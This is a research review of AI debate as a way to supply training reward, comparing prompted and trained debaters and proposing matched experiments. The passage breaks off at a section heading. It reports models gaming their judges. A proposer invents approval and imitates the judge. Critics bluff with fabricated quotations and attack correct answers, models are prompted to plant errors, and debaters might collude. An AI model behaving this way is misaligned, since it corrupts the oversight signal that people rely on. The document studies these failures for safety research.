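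One baseline problem concerned a secretary who always types the top letter of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible in the afternoon. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch. The correct answer is 704, since letter 9 could have been typed before lunch or could arrive at any point in the afternoon. Most of what Alice wrote after the calculation was imagined approval, including a remark that Bob could find no flaws. The judge repeated her assumption and accepted the answer.

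Alice's prompt told her to prepare for an opponent named Bob, but the baseline had no Bob. Debate may have helped partly because a real critique from Bob contradicts an endorsement Alice has invented, which makes inventing one much less useful. Late in debate training, Alice no longer showed these behaviours, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

### What Bob learned

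Bob's default prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest. A second prompt, which told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice, led to the same behaviour.

Bob settled on two kinds of critique. In some, he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified, and the judge found these convincing. In others, he quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won one or two of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

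The best critiques worked the way they are supposed to in debate theory. In one problem, two sums had to add up to 8 and Alice had to find their smallest possible product. She assumed that one of the sums could reach a certain lower bound. Bob replied, in fewer than 100 words, that at this bound a cubic equation had only one real root, while the problem required three positive ones. The judge tried at length to find the true minimum and failed, but it could confirm Bob's point and correctly ruled against Alice.

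In another debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, and Bob falsely accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with Alice.

Self-play win rates can't show how long the players kept learning, so the researchers matched each checkpoint of one player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither clearly improved, and the researchers saw no clear cycles in which old tactics came back. However, the opponents were only 5% of training apart, so the matches could have missed a slower cycle.

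### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

The standard judge could solve two thirds of the problems without help. To test a judge that had to rely on the debaters, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to under fifty words. They compared the baseline, ordinary debate, and a longer debate in which Alice answers Bob's critique before the judge decides.

The baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Ordinary debate did better, and debate with a rebuttal did best on both judge correlation and accuracy. With the rebuttal, Alice nearly matched her accuracy in ordinary debate with the standard judge. The weakened judge's correlation with the truth started lower but declined at about the same rate, so the researchers suspect the rate of decline matters more than the starting level. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

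The debates were poor. Bob relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem. He easily swayed the judge when Alice could not reply. Her replies used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in its short evaluations than it had without them.

In a milder published example, Alice had correctly solved a problem about two numbers x and y with xʸ = yˣ. Bob urged the judge to examine her calculus carefully but identified no mistake. Alice replied that her derivative was standard and explained what she had used it for, and the judge accepted her answer.

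An extra turn lets Alice correct a false accusation, but it also gives her, rather than Bob, the last word. The experiment can't separate these effects, because a judge that favours the last speaker would produce some of the same improvement, at least against a critic that wins too often.

### Players told to mislead

The researchers also prompted the players to be dishonest. They told Alice to solve each problem privately, plant a subtle error and defend the wrong answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they told Bob to always argue for the wrong verdict, attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones.

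Early in training, Alice obeyed instructions to give a wrong answer, but often clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number n such that n and its second to eighth roots, all rounded down, are all different from one another. Her method produced no solution, but she answered 1024 anyway. After several false starts, the judge found that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. In another case, Alice wrote in her visible solution that she was supposed to give a wrong answer.

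Accuracy started much lower than usual in these runs but recovered to a similar peak under each protocol with the standard judge. Later in training, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems. The baseline recovered too, so the reward was enough to override the prompt even without a critic. Debate added the same protection against hacking as before. With the weakened judge, the misaligned baseline hacked more slowly than the ordinary one, apparently because Alice spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to disregard her prompt.

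Bob's dishonesty was more persistent. His reward was always 1 − r, so it conflicted with the instruction to defend wrong solutions but matched the instruction to attack correct ones. With the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors that the judge believed. Even so, Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with ordinary prompts.

The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily learn to ignore a prompt when following it lowers its reward on most problems. A model that had acquired a deceptive aim during earlier training, and hid it whenever the judge was likely to notice, would be a much harder case.

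### Tricks that carry over to new problems

Training with the answer checker produced a much larger gap between training and validation reward than training with the judge. To investigate, the researchers repeated the ceiling and baseline runs with only 20% of the training problems. Training reward rose faster in both. With the answer checker, validation accuracy was lower than before and the gap widened considerably, while the baseline's gap widened only a little.

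The researchers conclude that learning to convince a judge, and to hack it, generalizes more easily than learning mathematics. They argue that this is because a judge's errors are similar on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. For example, imitating the judge's approval works on both geometry and probability questions, while a trick for solving one kind of geometry problem doesn't help with probability.

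Memorization could account for part of the gap. With an answer checker, a model can earn the full reward on a training problem by remembering the answer, which doesn't help it on other problems. That would widen the gap even if persuasion generalized no better than mathematics. The researchers say they don't fully understand the gap.

The baseline transcripts are more direct evidence, because Alice imitated the judge or Bob in almost every solution, whatever the problem was about. This is the "universal judge-hacking" that Arcadia Alignment had feared. It also means a small number of exploitable training problems could affect a model's behaviour on all the rest.

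### Frozen critics and other alternatives

In preliminary experiments, the researchers prompted an existing model to review Alice's solutions, without training it further. It did about as well as the baseline or worse, and they concluded that training Bob together with Alice is essential. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N results, in which optimizing the critic brought no clear benefit.

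The paper reports this finding in a single sentence, which also covers debates that permitted draws. It gives no figures or training curves for the finding and doesn't name the critic models used. A weak critic, or a prompt that made the critic concede too often, could have produced the same result.

In their own post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers propose a plausible reason why training the critic could matter. They suggest that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. A judge combined with a frozen critic is a fixed source of reward, whereas a critic in training can respond when Alice discovers a new trick. This explanation could hold even though the judge's performance held up after Bob stopped improving noticeably, a quarter of the way through training. Bob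 was still being trained, so a successful new trick from Alice would have changed what earned him reward.

Two attempts to improve the baseline without a critic also failed. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred received the whole reward. This was meant to let a correct solution expose the flaws in an incorrect one. Instead, Alice hacked the judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness and direct comparison trained her toward those preferences more efficiently.

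In the other, Alice had to write her solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and eventually fell faster. The researchers think the formatting took capacity away from the mathematics.

### A critic trained on the right answers

Bob stopped improving early, possibly because he had reached the limit of his ability. To test this, the researchers kept Alice's model fixed and trained Bob with the reference answers in two ways.

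When the researchers rewarded Bob for stating correctly whether Alice's answer was right, he learned to do so reasonably well on new problems, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. So Bob can learn to tell good solutions from bad ones, but he has trouble convincing the judge. The judge may change its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may be too noisy to learn from. The researchers have not determined which.

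The two rewards are not directly comparable with each other or with the reward in debate, where Bob never has to defend a correct solution. Even so, the experiment suggests a limit on how much a critic can help this judge. Making Bob better at mathematics would help little if the judge does not recognize a correct objection.

### The word limit and its cost

The main results depend on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. According to the post, accuracy then collapsed. The researchers now think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

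The researchers attribute some of Bob's advantage to the order of play. He sees Alice's solution before he writes and can tailor his attack to it, while she has to prepare for every possible critique. This is partly intentional, since Alice is meant to write solutions that survive hostile review. The advantage becomes a problem when Bob's best attack has nothing to do with the mathematics.

Debate worked with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but Bob was most aggressive at 150. He used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. The post describes him insisting, in capital letters, that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

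The length limit on critiques blocks some honest criticism as well as bluster, because a short critique can point out a wrong sign but may not have room to explain why a subtle argument fails. The limit also addresses only this judge's weakness for long arguments, so a judge with a different weakness would need a different rule.

Developers could detect the worst failure without knowing any answers, since they would easily notice a critic that wins nearly every debate. It is harder to find a limit that restrains Bob but still lets him be useful. The Google DeepMind team could compare its settings against reference answers, which developers won't have on the tasks that debate is meant for.

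### Debate as a source of reward

According to the post, the team cares more about using debate to train models than about using it once they are deployed. It expects each generation of AI systems to supply the reward for training the next, because people can't read task attempts that run to millions of words. People would design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Mistakes in the reward could affect a model's attitudes as well as its accuracy. For example, a coding agent that earns reward by altering its tests might come to accept any means of achieving its goal. Debate might prevent this by catching such cases during training. The experiments did not test this possibility, since they measured only mathematical accuracy and the judge's verdicts.

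The team is more cautious about using debate to oversee a model that may already be misaligned. Two copies of such a model could cooperate to fool the judge, and debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. The researchers would start with models that do not yet tend to collude, train them to debate, and perhaps run full debates occasionally after deployment as a check.

Debate also takes more training steps than the baseline, and the two roles may interfere with each other because they share one set of weights. Giving each role its own weights would double the memory required.

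Next, the team wants to reduce hacking in the later turns of a debate and move on to tasks with no answer checker. To measure progress on those tasks, it suggests training with smaller models and using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of ground truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but a trick that fooled both models would look like an improvement.

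## Which inference-only findings held up under training

Researchers have drawn six main conclusions from prompting debaters or selecting among their samples. The training experiments give some evidence about each, but only the conclusion about lone advocates held up without qualification.

| Claim | Prompting and selection | Training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy | Usually, with a hidden text; in three of five model pairs, with a visible task | Yes, by 2 to 9 points of judge accuracy in one study and 2 points of proposer accuracy in another | Held, but the margin depends on the baseline |
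| Better debaters make the judge more accurate | Yes with a hidden text, hardly at all without one | With a hidden text, 4 points in one study and no clear gain in another; on visible tasks, judges held steady at best | Held only with a hidden text, and weakly |
| Optimizing a lone advocate does not help the judge, and may hurt | Judge accuracy fell; answers got worse on one task and better on another | Judges did no better and often did worse | Held |
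| Rebuttals add little | No effect when the critic could agree; mixed effects when it had to attack | No effect with capable judges, a clear gain with a weakened one | Held only for capable judges |
| Optimizing the critic adds little | No clear gain over a prompted critic | A trained critic helped and frozen critics did not | Unresolved |
| Critics help the judge and do not mislead it | Judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones | Answers improved, but critics learned to attack correct solutions | First half held, second half failed |

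### Debate against a lone advocate

Debate still outperformed consultancy when the models were trained, but the margin depended on the kind of consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate beat single consultancy by nine points and double consultancy by only two.

The baselines also differ between the two kinds of experiment. The main prompted comparison by Elasky and colleagues uses full consultancy, in which the proposer writes a solution and then defends it for two rounds. In the single-player baseline of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge reads only the solution. Elasky and colleagues point out that the closest prompted equivalent is their "openings-only" consultancy, which also stops after the solution. In a later post, they report that a full defence produces far more false agreement than the solution alone. Debate's lead over full consultancy in prompted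 experiments therefore probably overstates the lead to expect in training.

A prompted experiment can also miss a benefit that appears only during training. In the Google DeepMind runs, the critic helped mainly by keeping accuracy from declining after its peak, which a prompted comparison can't show because the models aren't being trained. The model in those runs also started out slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems, so a test before training might have found that the critic helped the judge little. This is a guess, because a model can be better at checking solutions than at writing them.

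Inference-only and training results agree most closely on lone advocates. In Khan and colleagues' inference-only study, selection made consultants more convincing and the judge less accurate. Training left judge accuracy flat in Arnesen and colleagues' study, and in Wen and colleagues' study it made wrong answers harder for people to detect. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single model trained on an LLM judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every setup the team tried.

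However, the advocate's own answers often improve before they get worse. The DeepMind model's accuracy without a critic rose before it fell, and Wells and colleagues' single-player runs were still improving when they ended. Under selection, Arcadia Alignment saw accuracy rise by 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 but fall on LiveCodeBench. These results could come from different points on the rise-and-fall curve that Gao and colleagues measured. If so, a lone advocate that improves under best-of-10 might still get worse in a long training run.

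### When better debaters help the judge

Arnesen et al. present their four-point gain as evidence that the trend Khan et al. and Kenton et al. saw in prompted debates persists in training. The comparison with Khan et al. is reasonable because both studies hid a QuALITY story from a GPT-4-Turbo judge and told the debaters which answer to defend. But *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a similar setup in which stronger debaters did not clearly help.

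No training study has found the same trend on a task that the judge can see in full. On such tasks, the strength of prompted debaters made little difference to Kenton and colleagues' judges. In training, Wells and colleagues' judge got much worse, and the DeepMind judge slowly got worse even under debate.

Part of the explanation is that the text is hidden from the judge, and a stronger debater can supply more quotations from it. The structure of the game may explain more. Arnesen and colleagues argue that if an easy tactic, such as repetition, is equally persuasive for true and false claims, rewarding it should not make the judge more accurate. Rewarding it should not do much harm in a debate between two answers either, because both debaters learn the tactic and its effects cancel.

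A judge's biases toward tone do not cancel out between a proposer and a critic. If the critic's harsh tone shifts the judge's log-odds by 2 in the critic's favor, a judge that would have accepted a correct solution 82% of the time accepts it 38% of the time, and acceptance of a wrong solution falls from 38% to 8%. If 70% of solutions are correct, judge accuracy drops from 76% to 54%. The proposer can use a harsh or confident tone too, but the critic writes after seeing the solution and can adapt. This may be why the same kind of optimization helped the judge slightly in Arnesen and colleagues' symmetric game and hurt it in Wells and colleagues' asymmetric one.

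### When rebuttals matter

Rebuttals made little difference in most of the experiments, whether the debaters were prompted or trained, but they clearly helped the weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They seem to matter most when a critic attacks correct answers and the judge cannot dismiss the attack alone. A judge that can work through the algebra itself needs the proposer's reply less. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic could agree with the proposer, so a correct solution often needed no defence. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, and rebuttals raised accuracy on two of three datasets but lowered it on the third. The weakened DeepMind judge faced a critic that invented quotations.

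If this explanation is right, prompted experiments with cooperative critics will underestimate the value of rebuttals, because training tends to make critics hostile. Elasky and colleagues warn against treating their null result as evidence that rebuttals have no value in training. That value also depends on who speaks last, since Wells and colleagues' critic used its final turn to betray the proposer.

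### A prompted critic or a trained one

The studies disagree most about whether a prompted critic is better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that adding one raised proposer accuracy on all three of its datasets, and that selecting the most damaging critiques brought no detectable further gain. In the preliminary runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, frozen critics did about as well as no critic or worse, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Both groups let the proposer choose its own answer and measured how often it was correct, so different measures don't explain the disagreement.

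The Google DeepMind team explains that a proposer can learn over many steps what a fixed critic misses. The critic reads the same visible solution as the judge, so a sentence declaring the reasoning flawless might sway both. Only a critic that is also being trained could learn to ignore such sentences. This would explain why a frozen critic's benefit wears off. It explains less well why some runs did worse than the baseline, since a critic the proposer has learned to beat should leave the judge performing about as well as it would alone. In those runs, the critic may also have misled the judge or added noise.

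Best-of-10 selection may have been too weak to reveal the problem. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimizing the critic might help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the prompted critic. The researchers defend their method by noting that selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and was strong enough to overfit the judge on some tasks. But this shows only that selection could overfit a judge without a critic. Some of their accuracy curves with a critic were starting to bend downward at the strongest selection, which may be the first sign of overfitting.

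With rebuttals, each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost around $500. Without rebuttals, roughly the same number of calls would be enough to scale up to 1,000 solutions with 50 critiques each.

The tasks and judges also differed. In the main selection experiments, the judge had to answer in one word. The DeepMind judge reasoned at length and could solve two thirds of the problems itself, so a critic had less to contribute. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about LiveCodeBench problems, accuracy without a critic rose, while the results with a critic hardly changed. Debate with rebuttals came close to the maximum accuracy on two of the three datasets, so even an excellent critic could have added little there.

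The critics may have been the problem. Arcadia Alignment prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to argue against every solution and combined 50 critiques per solution. A training run normally uses only one, which makes the reward noisier. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic also wrote one critique per solution while it was being trained, and it helped. A better explanation would be a frozen critic that had less knowledge than the judge or conceded too readily.

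Training the critic may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the contest. In the DeepMind runs, one model played both roles, so practice at finding errors might have improved its own solutions. A model trained against a separate frozen critic doesn't get that practice. The researchers mention only the opposite possibility, that the two roles interfere with each other.

These explanations make different predictions:

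| Explanation | A training run with a frozen critic | Selection from much larger pools |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer learns new ways to beat the critic | Accuracy first exceeds the run without a critic, then falls back | The prompted critic keeps working |
| Best-of-10 was too weak | The same early lead and later fall | Accuracy falls as n grows, and an optimized critic begins to help |
| The tasks and judges differ | A lasting gain on LiveCodeBench but none on the DeepMind problems | The prompted critic adds little on the DeepMind problems at any n |
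| The frozen critics were poor | A better critic, told to attack, produces a gain | Replacing Sonnet with a weaker critic removes the gain |
| Practice at criticism improves solutions | No gain, and a trained critic with its own weights does not help either | No prediction |

The accuracy curves from the preliminary DeepMind runs would narrow the list of explanations. An early lead that later disappeared would favour one of the first two, while the absence of any lead would suggest that the cause was the task, the judge or the critic.

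Work on a related method gives some support to training the critic. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic against a generator on free-form tasks and attribute a reduction in reward hacking to criticism of the generator's current outputs. However, an external validator checks the critic's claims, so the critic has much less to gain from a false accusation than it would in debate, where it only has to convince the judge.

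The critic's objective may matter as much as how strongly the critic is optimized for it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses debaters called the Proposer and the Responder over T rounds. In the worst case, the Responder loses all T rounds whatever it does, so every strategy is equally good by that standard. In a constructed example, one pair of debaters that is optimal for worst-case loss leads to mistakes in at least a quarter of the rounds on average. If the debaters instead minimize regret, which compares their results with what they could have achieved, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. The two goals are equivalent for the Proposer in this example, so the difference comes from the Responder. The theory does not model language models in training, but it shows why testing a single objective for the critic isn't enough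 to determine whether optimizing critics is worthwhile.

### Why critics became misleading in training

In experiments with prompted critics, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three model pairs. In those pairs, it reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in the share of right answers the judge rejected. In training, the proposer's answers still improved, but Wells and colleagues' critic and the DeepMind critic both learned to win with baseless attacks.

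One reason is that Elasky and colleagues' critic had nothing to gain from a false accusation. The critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* could benefit from one, and it gradually stopped conceding during training even though its prompt told it to be honest. An experiment that only prompted the model with the same instructions would have measured just its behaviour before training.

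This can't explain the selection results, because Arcadia Alignment also used an adversarial critic. The critic's prompt forbade concessions, so every critique of a correct solution argued for a false verdict, and baseless critiques must have been common. They didn't reduce accuracy because a critic that lowers every score by a similar amount doesn't change how the solutions rank. The proposer's win rate did fall when the critic joined, but that alone doesn't show whether the judge is rejecting wrong solutions or right ones.

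Other features of the experiment probably restrained the critiques. The prompt asked for one to three paragraphs, so the critic could not keep lengthening its attacks, the tactic that worked on the DeepMind judge. The experiment also selected critiques separately for each solution, whereas training can make a critic routinely use a tone that won a few debates.

The contrast between selection and training is therefore smaller than it seems. Wells and colleagues' runs would have looked like a success if they had reported only proposer accuracy, and Arcadia Alignment's prompted critic might have looked worse with data on how often the judge rejected correct solutions.

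Carro and colleagues tested one possible defence, which was to replace the single judge with a panel, since different judges may not share the same weakness. They varied the panels' size, diversity and method of combining votes. But the debaters had no training against the panels, so the results can't show whether a critic would eventually find an argument that works on most of a panel's members.

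### Other differences between the studies

The prompted and trained experiments differ in much more than training, and any of these differences could be mistaken for its effect.

Assigning answers to consultants makes consultancy look worse than it would if the model could choose, and it prevents training from improving the answers. If selection among consultants with assigned answers lowers judge accuracy, while training with free choice of answers raises proposer accuracy, the difference could come from the rules about answers and doesn't show that training is safer than selection. But when debaters choose their answers freely, they may have nothing to argue about. Elasky and colleagues abandoned a version with two proposers after realizing that debaters rewarded only for their final answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

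Comparing Arnesen and colleagues' trained debaters, whose judge could not see the source text, with Kenton and colleagues' prompted debaters on tasks with no hidden text could also give the false impression that training caused the gain. Comparisons can mislead even when studies share a dataset. Khan and colleagues' judge was right in 76% of debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters that kept the best of 16 drafts. Arnesen and colleagues report 77% with a far smaller model of 8 billion parameters, averaged over training checkpoints. The similar scores do not mean that training the smaller model is equivalent to selecting from GPT-4-Turbo's drafts, because Arnesen and colleagues had also fine-tuned their judge, which had added five points in an earlier stage of the project.

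Some judges also change during the experiment. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* let the norms of debate develop as the debaters learned to convince the judge and the judge learned which norms led to accurate verdicts. Better verdicts could then come from a better judge, better debaters or both. The DeepMind judge never changed, which makes the debaters' effect easier to isolate but leaves the judge's weaknesses in place for the debaters to find.

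Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy can lead to opposite conclusions about the same run, as they do in Wells and colleagues' experiment. Most prompted studies report only judge accuracy, since their proposers don't change. A rise in proposer accuracy wouldn't replicate those results, because judge accuracy measures how well a judge labels answers, not how well a proposer produces them.

A judge's freedom to reason affects how useful a critic appears. A judge limited to one-word answers may need the critic to do its checking, which would exaggerate the critic's benefit for anyone planning to train with a judge that reasons. But reasoning does not always protect the judge. The DeepMind judge's evaluations became superficial during training without a critic, and testing it on ordinary solutions would not have revealed this.

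Saturation can hide an effect, and may have done so with Wells and colleagues' Qwen judge and on the two datasets where debate left Arcadia Alignment little room for improvement. In such cases, a null result is weak evidence that a better critic doesn't help. However, a researcher who picks only questions with plenty of room for improvement will see larger gains than they would from a training run on a broad mixture of problems.

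### The closest existing comparisons

No published study appears to have compared how selection and reinforcement learning change proposer accuracy in the same open-role debates, with the same models, task and judge. Arcadia Alignment says it intends to compare its selection results with full training runs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses the closely related problem of predicting, before reinforcement learning begins, how models will hack LLM judges.

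Two older projects partly test whether inference-only findings hold up under training. One of them, Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, raised the Elo rating of the same kind of debater both by best-of-N selection and by training. However, the judge changed between stages and the debaters argued for assigned answers. The experiment therefore shows that selection predicted that training would help debaters win, but not whether selection predicts that training would improve truthfulness.

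Wells and colleagues' prompted debates correctly suggested that the proposer would improve in training, but did not indicate how the critic would behave. One project can't establish a rule, but this result is consistent with the idea that prompted debates can be used to predict the direction in which the proposer will first change, though not how training will change the critic.

### The missing experiment

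A matched experiment would start with one open-weight model as both proposer and critic, one weaker judge with fixed weights, and one set of problems that the first model solves perhaps 40% of the time. The answers need reliable labels because wrong labels can make a judge's correct verdict look like a mistake, and Elasky and colleagues found that machine-generated labels in several datasets were often wrong. All the models should be able to reason before they write, and the judge should vote several times on each debate.

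The experiment would run selection and training under the same four conditions:

| Condition | Selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Choose the solutions that the judge scores highest | Train the proposer on the judge's score |
| Prompted critic | Choose solutions by their scores after ordinary critiques | Train the proposer against a frozen critic |
| Optimized critic | Choose the most damaging critiques as well | Train both players |
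| Correct answers | Choose solutions with an answer checker | Train the proposer on the answer checker |

Selection and training need to use the same number of critiques per solution. Averaging 50 critiques under selection but using only one in training would reintroduce a difference that the experiment is supposed to remove. In the training run with both players, each player should have its own weights. A second version of that run should have the players share weights, to test whether practice at criticism improves solutions.

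The researchers should publish their predictions based on selection before training starts. They might predict, for example, that having the prompted critic will work better than having no critic, and that optimizing the critic will add nothing. They could then check whether the conditions rank in the same order under training.

To compare selected and trained proposers fairly, researchers should measure each proposer's win rate against the same reference critic, with the same reference judge, because neither KL divergence nor self-play win rate is a suitable common scale. They can then plot proposer accuracy against this win rate. Arcadia Alignment expects the slope of this curve to carry over to training better than its height, but cautions that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

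Proposer accuracy alone would not reveal the problem with critics. At each checkpoint, the researchers should also record how often the judge accepts wrong solutions and rejects right ones, and how often the critic attacks a correct solution. They should test trained proposers against a critic from a different model family, which should expose the errors of a proposer that fools only the critic it trained against. If the proposer fools both critics, the weakness probably lies with the judge.

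It would also help to repeat the selection procedure with samples from several training checkpoints. Selection from the original model might predict the first tenth of training well and the rest badly. Fresh samples from a later checkpoint would show whether the method or the outdated samples caused the bad predictions. In the run with a frozen critic, they would also show whether and when the prompted critic stopped helping.

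When accuracy is near 75%, an experiment needs more than 7,000 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, such as the one in the DeepMind runs, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs only about 300 to detect a ten-point difference. Several attempts at the same question count for less because they are not independent. A small group would therefore do better to choose a task on which critics have a large effect than to look for a subtle effect on a standard benchmark.

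Cost is not the main obstacle for small models. Wells and colleagues spent roughly $250 on each run, so four conditions with three random seeds each would cost about $3,000 at that rate. Selection could cost more. At Arcadia Alignment's prices, 50 solutions with 50 critiques each and no rebuttals would cost about $25 per question, or $7,500 for 300 questions. An open-weight debater should be cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.6, however.

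Once the basic comparison works, the researchers could change one feature at a time by hiding a text from the judge, assigning the answers or requiring a one-word verdict. If selection and training agree in one version and disagree in another, the feature that changed affects how well selection predicts training. The prompted-critic condition should come first, because it would test the frozen-critic disagreement directly and requires training only one player.

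## What researchers without training access can test

Only the developers of the strongest commercial models can change those models' weights, but anyone can buy samples from them. With samples, researchers can test whether a judge gives correct answers higher scores, whether a critic has more knowledge than the judge, and whether even mild optimization breaks a protocol. Samples can't show what a debater would learn over many rounds of training.

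### Four levels of access

| Access | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text samples | Running debates, selecting among drafts, estimating the judge's confidence from repeated verdicts | Elasky and colleagues ran debates with Gemini and Claude models |
| Judge log-probabilities | Reading the judge's confidence from a single verdict | Arcadia Alignment scored debates with open-weight judges |
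| Fine-tuning of a hosted model | Teaching a judge from labelled debates, or a debater from winning speeches | George and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as a judge |
| Rented training of an open-weight model | Reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts | Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model |

All the large providers sell text samples, but access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to its next words, varies among commercial models. Anyone running an open-weight model can always get them, so Arcadia Alignment used only open-weight judges. With a proprietary judge, it would have had to pay for many verdicts on every debate.

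Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which a provider trains a private copy of its model on examples the customer uploads. In 2024, debate researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4-Turbo as judges. A team with this access could also fine-tune a debater on its own winning speeches, generate new speeches with the updated model and repeat, which is a crude form of training but does change the model's weights. Providers add and withdraw fine-tuning options as they replace their models, so a team should check the current documentation before planning around them.

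For full reinforcement learning, Wells and colleagues used Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models for customers without their own hardware.

The five tests below need only text samples. Most of them also need questions with known answers.

### Does the judge's score track correctness?

Before optimizing anything, a team can sample about 20 solutions to each question and have the judge score them. Selection and training both compare solutions to the same question, so a useful measure does too. For each question, the team can pair every right solution with every wrong one, then calculate A, the share of all pairs in which the right solution scores higher, counting ties as half. A judge that cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones gets an A of about 50%.

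A also predicts the first step of selection. If a share p of the solutions are correct, best-of-2 raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

With p at 40% and A at 70%, accuracy rises from 40% to 49.6%, assuming A is the same for every question. If A is below 50%, accuracy falls as soon as optimization begins. The result applies only to the beginning of optimization.

Small samples are risky here, especially if the team also used them to write the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning but only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge agreed with human labels on about 41% of the other 39.

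A strong model may give too few wrong answers to compare with its right ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoid this by telling the model which answer to defend and measuring how much more reward it gets for defending the true one. They published a Python package for this and tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as judge and some of the debaters using a calculator. Debate gave true answers a larger advantage in reward than any other protocol they tried. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because the consultant could manipulate the judge in conversation. The method assumes that a model told to defend a wrong answer behaves roughly like one that has chosen to, which may not be true of a model trained to win.

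### Does the critic know more, and does the judge check?

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking their two conditions before using debate to label answers: the critic must be better informed, and the judge must verify the critic's claims. If the protocol doesn't let the critic concede, the team has to ask the critic model separately whether it thinks the solution is right.

Comparing a critic with a judge takes many questions. Two null results based on roughly 950 programming problems per pair could rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points of macro-F1. With 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for one 14-point gain ran from 6 to 23 points. A team with 100 questions will therefore detect only large effects.

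Elasky and colleagues' measure of checking doesn't show whether the judge checked well. It is based on 51 to 89 correct verdicts per condition. In one group of debates, both debaters correctly said that a solution was right, and the judge overruled them after reading the rebuttals. The judge had often invented a counterexample, sometimes by making an arithmetic mistake. Its prompt had instructed it to verify everything independently.

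Researchers can test the judge more directly by giving it true critiques of wrong solutions and false critiques of right ones, all written in the same style. A judge that accepts both kinds equally often is trusting the critic, and would probably reward a critic for learning to bluff.

If the critic knows more than the judge and the judge can tell true critiques from false ones, the team has good reason to expect better labels from debate with this pair of models on this task. A prompted critic that knows no more than the judge will add little, although a trained one might do better.

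### Does accuracy fall as the win rate rises?

The next test samples N solutions, selects the one the judge scores highest, and plots proposer accuracy against N. The test is informative only if the win rate rises with N, because otherwise selection hasn't optimized anything. If the win rate rises while accuracy falls, the judge is already rewarding persuasive mistakes.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example of a model with five possible outputs and a scorer that ranks two rare, poor outputs highest. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. By my calculation from the paper's numbers, it is 0.67 at best-of-10 but 0.29 at best-of-100. A team that stopped its plot at best-of-10 would conclude that the scorer was safe. With a second scorer, which ranks a common, worthless output highest, the true reward falls from the start.

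Stronger selection also makes the estimate noisier. With a pool of N solutions and best-of-n selection, the result is about as precise as an average over

N(2n − 1)/n²

solutions. For a pool of 50, that is between nine and ten solutions at n = 10 and only five at n = 20. More questions usually help more than stronger selection. To calculate its uncertainty, Arcadia Alignment resampled the questions, then the solutions to each question, then the critiques of each solution. Treating every solution as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

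A team without log-probabilities has to score each solution by counting the judge's votes. Eight votes give only nine possible scores, so many solutions tie. Selection also favours lucky solutions, since one that the judge would accept 75% of the time gets all eight votes about one time in ten. The team should therefore select with one set of votes and measure the win rate with another.

### Does a second judge agree?

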